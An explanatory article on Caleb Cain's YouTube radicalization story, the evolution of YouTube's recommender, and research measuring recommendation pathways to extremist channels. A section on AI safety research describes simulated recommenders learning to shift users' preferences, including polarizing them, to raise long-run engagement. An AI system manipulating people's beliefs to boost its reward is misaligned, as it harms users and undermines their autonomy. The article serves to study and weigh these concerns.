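# Caleb Cain and "The Making of a YouTube Radical": what the story showed and what research has found since

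## What happened to Caleb Cain, and what does the viewing history show?

Caleb Cain is an American from West Virginia who spent several years watching far-right political videos on YouTube, came to share many of their views, and later publicly renounced those views. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, told Cain's story in the June 2019 article *The Making of a YouTube Radical* and returned to it in the 2020 podcast *Rabbit Hole*. Cain has since become a standard example in arguments about whether the software that recommends videos can turn people into extremists.

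People cite the case to support three claims: that YouTube showed Cain far-right videos, that this changed his beliefs, and that the same thing happens to many other viewers. One man's viewing history could in principle settle the first claim, but it provides only weak evidence about the second and almost none about the third.

YouTube's recommender is the software that chooses which videos appear on a viewer's homepage and beside or after the video they are watching. In a joint television interview, PBS's *Caleb Cain and Kevin Roose on Radicalization and YouTube* (2019), Roose said the recommender accounts for something like 70 percent of all the time people spend on the site. A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that grows more extreme as the viewer follows it. A filter bubble is a set of recommendations that matches the viewer's existing views without necessarily growing more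 extreme.

Cain began as a liberal, and a filter bubble would have kept him one. A student's *Podcast Review* (2024) nevertheless concludes that what happened to him matches an example of a filter bubble given by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer featured in the first podcast episode. In the example, which is about protests in Cairo, people who started with videos from either the protesters' side or the police side got more videos from the same side.

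Researchers also sort political channels into groups. They call white nationalist channels "alt-right" and a milder far right "alt-lite". The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a set of contrarian critics of progressive politics; the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) credits the name to Eric Weinstein, a managing director at Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. One theory holds that people move step by step from the milder groups to the more extreme ones. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks hate groups, examined the stories of 74 users of a white nationalist forum in *McInnes, Molyneux, and 4chan* (2018). Many said alt-lite figures first introduced them to committed white nationalists. The center described the users as led "either by their own curiosity or an algorithm", and Cain's story is ambiguous in the same way.

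### Into the far right and out again

Cain's grandparents raised him in a small, poor, rural town. He was a progressive and opinionated child, according to *How a young white supremacist did a radical u-turn* (2020), a profile by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ. He went to community college hoping to become an engineer, but dropped out at 21 and moved back home. He was depressed and spent much of his time in bed watching videos.

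According to Roose, YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian broadcaster, to Cain in late 2014. Cain later told PBS that Molyneux's show was part therapy lessons and part induction into libertarian ideology. The advice seemed to work. Cain told RNZ that he got out of bed, got a job and found a girlfriend, and that when Molyneux turned to politics, "I just fell right into it".

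Over the next two years he moved on to Steven Crowder, a conservative comedian, Paul Joseph Watson of the conspiracy site Infowars, and Lauren Southern, a far-right Canadian activist. At 1:41 a.m. on the night of the 2016 election, he put on a Crowder live stream titled "TRUMP WINS!" Roose wrote that by then Cain's "transformation was complete". After the election Cain went further, to openly white nationalist channels. He told PBS that listening to Jared Taylor, a veteran white nationalist, was "the bottom of the barrel".

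Cain told Roose that he never accepted Holocaust denial or the need for a white ethnostate, but he told PBS that he had believed in "race realism", the doctrine that differences between races in IQ and crime are genetic. He had also believed that feminism was a plot to emasculate men and that Muslims were invading Europe to replace its population. Some retellings go further. The PBS program's host introduced Cain as someone who had "embraced white nationalism", and RNZ called him a white supremacist in its headline, but Cain says he rejected a state for whites only, which is the central demand of white nationalism.

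YouTube also helped Cain find his way out of the far right. Roose wrote that in 2018 a new kind of left-wing video began appearing in Cain's recommendations, from creators including Destiny, a liberal streamer, and ContraPoints, the channel of the former philosopher Natalie Wynn. Wynn belongs to a loose group called BreadTube, named after Peter Kropotkin's anarchist book *The Conquest of Bread*. According to The Western Journal's *Here's What Conservatives Are Missing About NYT's Report on YouTube Radicalizing People* (2019), BreadTube creators cover the same subjects as far-right creators, and sometimes answer their videos directly, so that the recommender will offer their work to the same audience. One of Wynn's videos traced "cultural Marxism", the supposed communist capture of Hollywood and the universities, to a Nazi conspiracy theory about Jews. Cain had believed in cultural Marxism,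 and on PBS he called this a "watershed moment".

### What the log can establish

Roose's evidence was long interviews with Cain and a download of Cain's YouTube history, which listed more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches going back to 2015. Cain watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than twice as many as in 2015.

The viewing history is much better evidence than most stories of online radicalization have. It shows that Cain watched many of these people's videos and roughly when he watched them, which would be hard to establish reliably from memory alone.

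But the log starts too late to include the Molyneux recommendation that opens the story, which dates from late 2014. The evidence for this recommendation, the most important in the case, is Cain's memory of it more than four years later. Going by the yearly figures, Cain watched fewer than 6,000 of the logged videos in 2015 and 2016 combined, so more than half of the log covers the period after Roose considered the transformation complete. If the log begins partway through 2015, some of the apparent doubling in 2016 is due to the incomplete first year.

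The more basic problem is that a watch history records only what someone watched, not what YouTube recommended or what the viewer saw on the homepage and ignored. The entry for a given Crowder video would look the same whether Cain reached it from the "up next" list, from a subscription, from a link on a message board, or by going to Crowder's channel because he liked Crowder.

The history contains about one search for every five videos, so if each search led to a single video, about four-fifths of Cain's viewing began some other way. He could have reached those videos through recommendations, subscriptions or habit. Telling these apart would require YouTube's own records of what it offered him and what he clicked. In CJR's *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020), Mathew Ingram reported that researchers complained the company shares very little data of this kind with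 outsiders.

Cain's viewing also followed a messier order than a rabbit hole would predict, since the milder channels should come first. *Everything About The NYT 'Making Of A YouTube Radical' Piece Is Dishonest*, a hostile column by Knowles for the conservative Daily Wire, quotes the captions that accompanied Roose's chart. They put Molyneux in 2015 and 2016, and Intellectual Dark Web figures such as Joe Rogan and Dave Rubin in 2017. According to the captions, Cain also began watching more left-wing channels during 2017, but according to the article's text, the new left-wing videos reached his recommendations in 2018. Knowles called this an inconsistency. It may not be one, since Cain could have watched some left-wing channels before BreadTube videos were recommended to him, but in that case his move leftward started before the recommendations credited with it.

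### Do the podcast and the interviews fill the gaps?

The first three episodes of The New York Times' *Rabbit Hole* (2020), released weekly from April 16, retell Cain's story in about an hour and a half. They start with his escape into the internet, trace his descent "inch by inch", as the second episode's blurb puts it, and follow him until he starts making videos himself. Listeners hear Cain and clips of what he watched. Podcast Review's *On Rabbit Hole, Culture Wars and Algorithms Collide* mentions songs from *Frozen* in his viewing history and gives its span as four years, so it starts no earlier than the history in the article.

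In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Kevin Munger, a political scientist who studies YouTube, thought the podcast's reporting was fair but its emphasis on the recommender was mistaken. In his summary, Cain watched a Molyneux video that YouTube had recommended, watched many more, then saw Molyneux as a guest on Joe Rogan's show and got hooked on the wider scene. Guest appearances introduce one host's audience to another host even without a recommender. Munger also quotes the podcast on how Cain's viewing grew to fill the whole day after he got a warehouse job where he could wear earphones. So at least part of the increase has an explanation unrelated to YouTube's software.

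Munger then asks how different the recommender would have had to be to prevent Cain's radicalization, which the log cannot show. Molyneux was popular, and almost any way of choosing which videos to show people would have put his in front of some depressed young men looking for advice.

Cain's interviews don't settle where the first video came from either. On CNN, four days after the article appeared, he said that he turned to YouTube and "found" Molyneux, according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Man who was pulled into the far-right through YouTube*. On PBS he said that a "rabbit hole of self-help" had led him there. Both phrases could describe either a recommendation or a search. When the CNN host suggested that YouTube had directed him to more and more extreme videos, Cain neither confirmed nor denied it. He talked instead about extremists "taking advantage of this algorithm", which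 optimizes only for keeping people watching.

His account of leaving also changed. In March 2020, while visiting New Zealand for the first anniversary of the Christchurch mosque attacks, he described the attacks as the turning point. He told RNZ that he had believed in the Great Replacement, the theory named in the gunman's manifesto, and "saw myself in that guy". If he still held a diluted version of those ideas in March 2019, the left-wing videos he watched in 2018 had not fully changed his mind. Cain did say on PBS that there was no single moment, so the versions can be reconciled. The differences are still a reason not to rely heavily on his memory for the exact sequence of events, and his memory is the only source for late 2014.

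### The critics and the article's hedges

Much of the immediate anger was about the collage that opened the article. It showed faces from Cain's viewing history, with Milton Friedman, Jordan Peterson, Dave Rubin and the YouTuber Philip DeFranco alongside Alex Jones of Infowars. Rubin called it libelous. The Federalist's *'Radicalized' YouTuber Article Shows A New York Times Threatened By Conservative Competition* (2019) records Roose's reply that the collage was a sample of what Cain had watched, "Some far-right, some not". DeFranco answered that many people only skim or read headlines. Roose's description of the log was accurate, but DeFranco had the stronger argument, because readers who saw only the faces and the headline couldn't know that the collage included people who weren't far-right.

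The Federalist and Knowles both later argued that Cain was never radical, just a Trump supporter with traditional views about men and women. That is hard to reconcile with what he told PBS about race and replacement.

The viewing history has 12,000 rows of data, but they all concern one man, whom Roose sought out because he had been radicalized. The journalist Tim Pool, quoted in The Western Journal, complained that "There is no data, its an anecdote". He was wrong about the data but right that the story is an anecdote. Roose had also talked to other extremists, and told PBS that about 75 percent of those he had talked to got started on YouTube. But he could not learn from these interviews how many people watched the same videos and were not radicalized. Nearly every young American uses YouTube, so a high share of young extremists would mention it in their stories even if the site had no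 effect on them.

Roose's text was more careful than its presentation. He wrote that the evidence suggested YouTube "may have played a role" in steering Cain. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Down, Down, Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole*, he attributed the phrase "dangerous on-ramp to extremism" to critics and independent researchers, and said that YouTube built the on-ramp "inadvertently". Roose also told Cain that he seemed to have climbed out of a right-wing rabbit hole and jumped into a left-wing one. In WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), Roose said the article was also about mental health, and about alienated young men who look for help and find people with a partisan agenda.

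Quillette's *Culture War Churn and the YouTube Rabbit-Hole* (2019) accepted that YouTube pulls people in but disputed how much this matters. It treated Cain as an example of "churn," in which people join and leave political camps all the time, and cited the 13 percent of American partisans who had switched affiliation in five years. But changing party is a much smaller step than adopting race realism, and Cain's detour lasted about four years.

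Mark Ledwich, a software engineer whose own study had found that the recommender pushed viewers toward mainstream content, accused Roose of spreading a myth. The two were still arguing in January 2021, when they debated on the podcast episode *Does YouTube Radicalize?* (2021). As CJR reported, critics of Ledwich replied that his study included no personalized recommendations, whereas Roose had worked from a real person's account. They had a point about the study, but the viewing history Cain downloaded contained no recommendations of any kind. In the same discussion, Becca Lewis, a researcher of online extremism, argued that YouTube could remove its recommender entirely and remain one of the largest sources of far-right propaganda.

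The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems, lists the case as incident 263, under the title *YouTube Recommendations Implicated in Political Radicalization of User*. The entry records only that YouTube's algorithms "were alleged" to have pushed young men toward extremism. Its only source is Roose's article, so it adds no independent evidence. It dates the incident to September 1, 2015, months after the Molyneux video.

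### Cain's own explanation

Cain has never described the recommender as the main cause of his radicalization. In 2019 he talked mostly about depression, isolation and the lack of mental health support when he was growing up. He told PBS that Molyneux had been a father figure to him, and that it was "no coincidence" that someone from a disenfranchised community in West Virginia had fallen into this. He thought deplatforming and changes to algorithms would not be enough without health care, education and jobs. He was almost fatalistic about the recommender, saying that YouTube could pull people out as easily as it pushed them in and that "It's all about chance".

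He had also told Roose "I was brainwashed", a line that was widely repeated. By 2024 he had rejected that description. According to BriefRead's *Faraday Speaks*, a brief summary of a long video interview, Cain complained that journalists and researchers had fitted him to their own narratives by portraying him as a man with no agency, brainwashed by technology. He also rejected the idea of a "pipeline" to the alt-right, saying he had been looking for solutions to real problems and had made choices along the way.

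## How did YouTube's recommender work, and what did the company change?

By the time Cain's story came out in 2019, YouTube had rebuilt the recommender that he remembers offering him Molyneux in late 2014. The version that caused the most alarm probably arrived too late to have radicalized him.

### From clicks to watch time

For years the recommender favored videos that got a lot of clicks, and creators learned to attract clicks with misleading titles and racy thumbnails. YouTube compared this approach to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, the March 2012 post that made this comparison, the company said it would give more weight to watch time, the minutes viewers spend watching.

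Ranking videos by watch time can give very different results from ranking them by clicks. Suppose one in ten viewers shown a sensational clip click on it and leave after 30 seconds, while one in fifty shown a long political talk click on it and stay for 40 minutes. The clip gets five times as many clicks per showing, but it averages only three seconds of watch time, compared with 48 seconds for the talk.

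Roose argued in The New York Times that the change suited the far right, whose creators were already making long video essays and video podcasts. A month after the change, YouTube let all creators earn money from ads, which gave them a reason to make more videos. Roose didn't think YouTube intended to help the far right, and the change would also have suited other videos people watch for an hour at a time, such as lectures or video game streams.

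In August 2012 YouTube said it now favored videos that would keep people watching, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". So the company was pushing for longer viewing sessions years before it used the more advanced methods that critics later blamed for that push.

A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw (*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, 2019) that the recommender had shifted its focus in 2016 to "satisfaction", which the company gauges from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Becca Lewis pointed out to them that extremists' fans are satisfied too. The five latest videos on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes.

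### The neural network

In 2015 a team from Google Brain, an AI division of Google, began rebuilding the recommender around neural networks. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described a system with two parts, one to generate a list of candidate videos and one to rank them.

Candidate generation cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred. According to a summary of the paper, The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the system represents each video as a list of numbers and averages the lists for everything the viewer has watched. It combines that average with the viewer's searches, location and demographic information, then looks for the videos that fit best. Ranking then scores those few hundred videos using many more details, especially how the viewer has interacted with similar videos. When the engineers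 trained the ranking model, they weighted each click by how long the person then watched. The score therefore estimates expected watch time, which was 3 seconds for the clip and 48 for the talk.

The engineers got the best results by training candidate generation to predict the next video a person would watch, because people watch things in a certain order. They gave the example of music fans, who often start with the most popular artists in a genre and move on to smaller niches. In politics, if enough of Crowder's viewers went on to watch Jared Taylor, the same method could learn to suggest Taylor to other Crowder viewers without any information about what either man believed. This is probably the simplest way for a recommender to create a rabbit hole, although earlier viewers would already have taken the same path.

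Current and former employees described a different problem to The New York Times, saying that the neural network tended to pigeonhole people by recommending videos similar to ones they had already seen, until they got bored. They were describing a filter bubble in the system that YouTube was introducing as Cain moved to the right.

### Reinforce

Google Brain's answer to the boredom was Reinforce, a recommender that used reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the results of its choices, including results that come later. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, explained the method. Each recommendation gets credit for what the viewer does next and for what the viewer does after that:

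R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the recommendation itself, r₁ is the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ were 0.9 and someone watched three recommended videos in a row, each worth one point, the first recommendation would earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points. An equally enjoyable video that ended the session would earn only one point. Recommendations that nobody clicks earn nothing.

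Reinforce had to learn mostly from records of what older systems had shown people, and these records were lopsided. A video that the old systems rarely showed had few chances to prove itself. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by giving each recorded watch a weight:

weight = new system's probability of showing the video ÷ old system's probability of showing it

Suppose the old system showed video A 20% of the time and video B 2% of the time, and the new one would show each 10% of the time. Each watch of A then counts as 0.5 and each watch of B as 5. If viewers watch either video half the times it is recommended, 1,000 recommendations from the old system would produce 100 watches of A and 10 of B. Weighting brings both totals to 50. Without it, A would look ten times better only because the old system showed it ten times as often.

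The weights can become very large for videos the old system almost never showed, so a few lucky watches could strongly affect training. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the weights at about 20. They also multiplied each weight by K(1 − p)^(K−1) to account for YouTube recommending many videos at once. Here p is the new system's probability of picking the video in one draw, and K is the number of draws. They set K to 16, which makes the multiplier close to 16 for a video the system hardly ever picks, about 3.3 when p is 10%, and almost zero when p is 50%. Once a video is very likely to appear on the page, training stops raising its probability, so other videos can be recommended too.

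Chen and colleagues first tried the correction on ten imaginary videos, using records from an old system that had favored the worst ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the uncorrected system favored middling videos, while the corrected system found the best one. In a live test on YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most recommended videos. Watch time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The adjustment for showing many videos at once then raised watch time by 0.85%.

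In a February 2019 talk that The New York Times reported, Minmin Chen called Reinforce YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1 percent. She said it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending what was familiar. Roose called Reinforce "a kind of long-term addiction machine". A YouTube spokesman disputed that it was the most successful launch and said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by removing a bias toward popular videos.

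Both descriptions fit the paper. The weights work as the spokesman said, but he left out the other half of the method, which rewards a recommendation for the viewing that follows it. "State" is a reinforcement learning term, which here means the list of numbers that summarizes a viewer's history and changes with every video watched. Leading someone to a different state could mean getting a cooking fan to try gardening, or getting a gamer to watch antifeminist rants. Chen and colleagues reported how much people watched but not what the videos were about, so their results don't show how often either happened.

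Still, "addiction machine" seems too strong. Reinforce added up rewards over only 4 to 10 hours, so a recommendation got no direct credit for changing someone's tastes in a way that produced rewards weeks later. Reinforce was also one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranking model decided which of their suggestions people saw.

Chen and colleagues give no launch date for Reinforce, but it was in use by the time their paper came out in December 2018. If it was the best launch in the two years before February 2019, it went live in 2017 or later. Cain moved from liberal to far right between late 2014 and the end of 2016, so Reinforce almost certainly had nothing to do with that change, unless he was in a small early test. It could have affected what he saw after the election, including the left-wing videos recommended to him in 2018. If Reinforce broadened what people watched, as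 Chen said, that effect is more consistent with his leaving the far right than with his joining it.

Work on the neural network began only in 2015, after Cain had watched his first Molyneux video. If YouTube did recommend that video, it used the older system, which favored watch time.

### Could a recommender gain by changing its viewers?

AI safety researchers have a more general worry about systems like Reinforce. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarizes his argument that a recommender aiming at long-run engagement might learn to choose items for their effect on people's interests and beliefs, as well as for their fit with existing interests.

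The argument assumes that what people watch changes what they want to watch later, and that some tastes are easier to serve than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible reasons for the second assumption. There may be more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. If both assumptions hold, moving a viewer toward an easily served taste brings in more reward later, so training will favor recommendations that do this. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the software has no concept of politics.

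*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon, in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A recommender that predicts clicks can score better by predicting well, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The researchers simulated a news site where readers became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and used the site less if they disliked what they saw. They had programmed in this shift in interests, but they found that it was faster and larger when they trained 20 recommenders side by side and kept replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best, even though each recommender's own objective was only to predict the next click.

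This makes Reinforce's window of 4 to 10 hours somewhat less reassuring. YouTube's engineers also choose between versions of the system by running two of them on real viewers for several days and comparing results such as watch time. That could favor a version that changes people's tastes, even if neither version plans that far ahead. But Krueger and colleagues did not test this kind of selection, and a few days is much shorter than the two years Cain took.

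Kasirzadeh and Evans had a reinforcement learning system recommend a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article to a simulated user 30 times. Their "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking anything else. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more partisan, which some research on social media supports. The system learned which side a user was on, spent roughly the second quarter of the session showing articles from the other side, and then showed the now more partisan user articles from their own side. It did this consistently, even though a simple strategy that didn't depend on polarizing anyone got about as many clicks.

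The result doesn't match Cain's story. Under the rule in this simulation, showing right-wing material to a liberal like Cain would have made him more liberal. The experiment shows that a system can discover and exploit whatever ways of changing people exist in its environment, but not how real people can be changed.

Carroll and colleagues compared how simulated users' preferences changed under several recommenders with how they would change under random recommendations. A reinforcement learning recommender drove preferences toward a single spot, and one that optimized only for the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The reinforcement learning recommender scored 35% worse on their measure of unwanted change. Dropping reinforcement learning would therefore not remove the problem entirely.

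All of these results come from simulated people. Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". The published record shows that one part of YouTube's recommender earned rewards for later viewing, but not that this part learned to change anyone's politics or that people with extreme views were easier for it to serve.

### YouTube's response

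YouTube officials told The New York Times that the recommender did not steer people to more extreme videos. They said internal tests had found that people who watched one extreme video were, on average, then recommended more moderate ones. They declined to share the data or give any examples. Even if the finding is correct, it is weak evidence for their claim, because almost everything on YouTube is more moderate than an extreme video and nearly any recommender would produce the same result. A better test would start from videos by someone like Crowder and count how often the recommendations that follow lead to more extreme ones. Even then, an average could hide a small number of viewers who were led to more extreme videos.

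YouTube was nonetheless already changing the system. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", its name for videos that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, flat-earth claims and falsehoods about 9/11. The videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

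In *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in late 2019, YouTube explained how it decides which videos to demote. Outside evaluators rate a sample of videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each video, and certified experts such as doctors assess some subjects. Engineers use the consensus ratings to train models that check hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The policy therefore depends on how well the models judge videos that no evaluator has seen.

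In June 2019, just before Roose's article came out, YouTube also tightened its hate-speech rules. Benton (2019) reported for Nieman Lab that the company banned videos that justified discrimination or segregation by claiming one group is superior, and videos that denied the Holocaust or the Sandy Hook school shooting. YouTube also said the January change had cut the views borderline content got from recommendations in the United States by more than half.

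Later that year YouTube gave a larger figure. It said it had made more than 30 changes since January, and that US watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by 70% on average. It was comparing four weeks in September and October with January.

The figure leaves out viewing that comes from subscriptions, searches and links on other sites, as well as all viewing outside the United States. Suppose Americans had watched 100 hours of this material, 40 of them through non-subscribed recommendations. A 70% fall in those 40 hours would cut the total by 28%, or by less if some people went looking for the videos themselves. If YouTube counted a Molyneux video as borderline, the measure would include a newcomer who watched it through a recommendation, but not someone who already subscribed to his channel. YouTube also decided what counted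 as borderline, and some of the fall may have come from the June rules, under which it removed certain videos. YouTube said that borderline content and harmful misinformation together made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, less than meditation videos. That share is an average, so it is a poor guide to the viewing of people like Cain, who watched far more of such material than most.

Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, discussed the company's role with Roose in a 2020 episode of *Rabbit Hole*. In the title of his essay, Munger accuses her of wanting people to think the algorithm is all-powerful. That belief could be convenient for YouTube because, if the algorithm caused the problem, adjusting it would be the solution, and there would be less reason to ask why so many people wanted to watch Molyneux. In an early 2019 blog post that Bergen and Shaw quote, Wojcicki had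 instead emphasized "the bad actions of a few individuals," which she wrote could hurt all creators.

In June 2020 YouTube removed Molyneux's channel, along with those of Taylor's magazine *American Renaissance*, the former Klan leader David Duke and the white nationalist Richard Spencer. Unlike demotion, removal also cut off subscribers and people searching for the videos. The bans may not be permanent, because in October 2025 YouTube announced that some creators whose channels it had terminated could apply to start new ones after a year. It said it would consider how severe or persistent their violations had been.

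It is less clear how YouTube demotes borderline content today. Its 50% and 70% figures date from 2019, and the company has since changed the recommender again. In the talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, Tandon (2025) described a "Large Recommender Model" based on Gemini, Google's large language model. It turns videos into tokens, the units such models use in place of words, and learns from the sequences of videos people watch. According to the transcript published by AI Engineer, the talk's host, YouTube was already using the model to find candidate videos and was still experimenting with it for ranking.

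## How often do recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos?

YouTube said its internal tests cleared its recommender but would not share them, so outside researchers have had to make their own estimates of how often recommendations lead people to extreme videos. They have mostly used two methods, each of which misses something the other captures.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers set up automated browsers that pose as viewers and record what YouTube recommends to them. Some sock puppets have no viewing history. Others first watch, say, 100 right-wing videos so that YouTube will treat them as right-wing viewers. These audits show what YouTube recommends but not how people would respond, because a sock puppet usually plays whatever comes next, while a person can search for something else or stop watching.

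A panel study records what a group of real people watch over months or years but, like Cain's viewing history, usually not what YouTube recommended to them. To separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own taste, researchers later built counterfactual bots, which copy a real viewer's history and then follow only recommendations. Neither audits nor viewing records show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

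### Commenters and anonymous viewers

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) studied 281 channels from the Intellectual Dark Web, the alt-lite and the alt-right, along with 68 large media channels for comparison. In late May 2019, shortly before Roose's article came out, the researchers collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos, some over a decade old.

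"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" used comments as a substitute for viewing records, which the researchers could not see. It tracked whether people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite channels later commented on alt-right videos. Among those from 2017 who could still be tracked in 2018, about 12% did, or more than 60,000 people, and most of them commented on only one or two alt-right videos. The share was about 5% among people who had started on the media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite channels.

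Hostile comments probably matter little here, since the researchers read 900 random comments and found only five that criticized the video. A bigger problem is that alt-right channels had published only a little over 20% of their videos before 2016, so people who liked this kind of politics early on had mostly milder channels to comment on. Some of the apparent migration could be an existing audience finding new channels. The researchers also tracked only movement toward the alt-right, so someone who later left, as Cain did, would still count as having moved toward it.

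None of this shows why the commenters moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gathered more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019, using browsers with no viewing history, and simulated a viewer who follows five of them at random. When the simulated viewer started from an alt-lite channel and followed YouTube's suggestions of other channels, it came across an alt-right channel about one time in 25. When it followed video recommendations, the kind Cain described, it did so about one time in 2,000. Even that is probably too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations of videos from outside the 349 channels, which made up more than three-quarters of the total.

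Horta Ribeiro (2019) complained in *Comments on "Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube"* that critics had attacked claims the paper didn't make and ignored its caveats. His complaint was reasonable, since the paper says that its data do not support bold claims about the recommender. The finding about commenters is much stronger than the finding about recommendations, but people who cite the study as proof that the algorithm radicalizes viewers tend to treat the two as one.

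Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, a postdoctoral scholar at Berkeley, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in December 2019. They sorted 816 channels into political categories and looked at what YouTube recommended alongside their videos. As quoted in Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024), they found that the recommender disadvantaged channels outside the mainstream media, especially white identitarian and conspiracy channels. They concluded that it was "more likely to steer people away from extremist content rather than vice versa."

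*Algorithmic Extremism* used recommendations collected without logging in, so YouTube had no viewing history to personalize them with. According to Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying YouTube radicalization with his students, argued that this made the study's design unsound. A more sympathetic critic, sanchom, wrote in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"* that the data were valuable but described only a new user's experience. Ledwich, who co-wrote the paper, replied in an interview reported by the Columbia Journalism Review that much of the research on the other side also used anonymous data.

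He was right, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations are an example, but that is a reason to doubt both sets of results rather than a defense of his own. Tubefilter (2019) went too far in the other direction by claiming that the algorithm could not possibly lead a logged-out viewer to increasingly radical videos. Recommendations depend on the current video as well as the viewer's history, so a chain of them could still become more extreme. Ledwich and Zaitsev's data are evidence against this happening, but they provide little evidence about whether recommendations become more extreme as YouTube learns a viewer's tastes.

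Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) covered seven studies of extremist content on YouTube, six of which implicated the recommender in creating pathways to it. In one of the six, researchers found that viewers could get from anti-extremist videos to extremist ones in two clicks. But on a site with billions of videos, such a path can exist even if almost nobody takes it, so counting studies doesn't settle the disagreement either.

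### What real people watched, 2016 to 2019

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used desktop browsing data from 309,813 Americans on a panel run by Nielsen, the audience-measurement company. The data run from January 2016 to December 2019 and include about 21 million YouTube video views. They are probably the best record of what people watched before and during YouTube's 2019 changes. They overlap with Cain's most intense year of viewing and his later break with the far right, but not with 2014 and 2015, when he started.

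If recommendations were leading people to the far right, far-right videos should become more common as a viewing session goes on. In sessions of at least 20 videos, the share of far-right videos stayed almost constant and was slightly higher near the beginning. Longer sessions did not contain a larger share of far-right videos than shorter ones.

The researchers also checked which page each person had visited just before a far-right video. It was another YouTube video 36% of the time and the YouTube homepage 8% of the time, so recommendations could explain at most about 44% of these views, compared with 51% for mainstream left-wing videos. Another 41% of far-right views came directly from other websites. The true share from recommendations could be somewhat higher, because a video playing in a background tab can be miscounted as a visit from another site.

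Far-right viewers were a small group that did not grow over the four years. On average, about 335,000 Americans watched at least some far-right content each month. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested whether "anti-woke" channels, a category made up mostly of the Intellectual Dark Web and similar channels, led viewers to far-right ones. Of the people who mainly watched anti-woke channels one month, about 2% mainly watched far-right channels the next, while 6% of far-right viewers switched to anti-woke channels.

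Because that 2% is a monthly rate, it can make a slow process look negligible. If everyone who kept watching anti-woke channels had the same 2% chance of switching each month, more than 20% of them would switch within a year. The chance probably differs from person to person, though, and many of the people who switch may switch back.

The study's main weakness is that Nielsen did not record what YouTube recommended. The researchers had to infer the recommender's influence from the order in which people watched things, and their test could detect only changes within a single session. Cain moved to the far right over about two years. If recommendations had gradually changed his tastes, he would have started later sessions by choosing far-right videos himself, and the line would still be flat. Hosseinmardi and colleagues wrote that their results apply to the population and reveal little about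 the possible radicalization of individuals or small groups.

### A panel that recorded the recommendations

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July 21 and December 31, 2020. For each YouTube video a participant opened, the extension saved a copy of the page, including about 20 recommendations and whether the participant subscribed to the channel. The researchers recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed resentment toward women or Black people, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

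Researchers used lists from earlier studies to classify 322 channels as "alternative", including Crowder's and Joe Rogan's, and 290 as "extremist", including Molyneux's and David Duke's. During the study, 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel.

Their definition of a rabbit-hole event had four conditions. The table shows how many visits and people remained as they added each one.

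| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

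Events that ended at an extremist channel, as opposed to an alternative one, made up only 0.002% of visits and involved 1.0% of participants.

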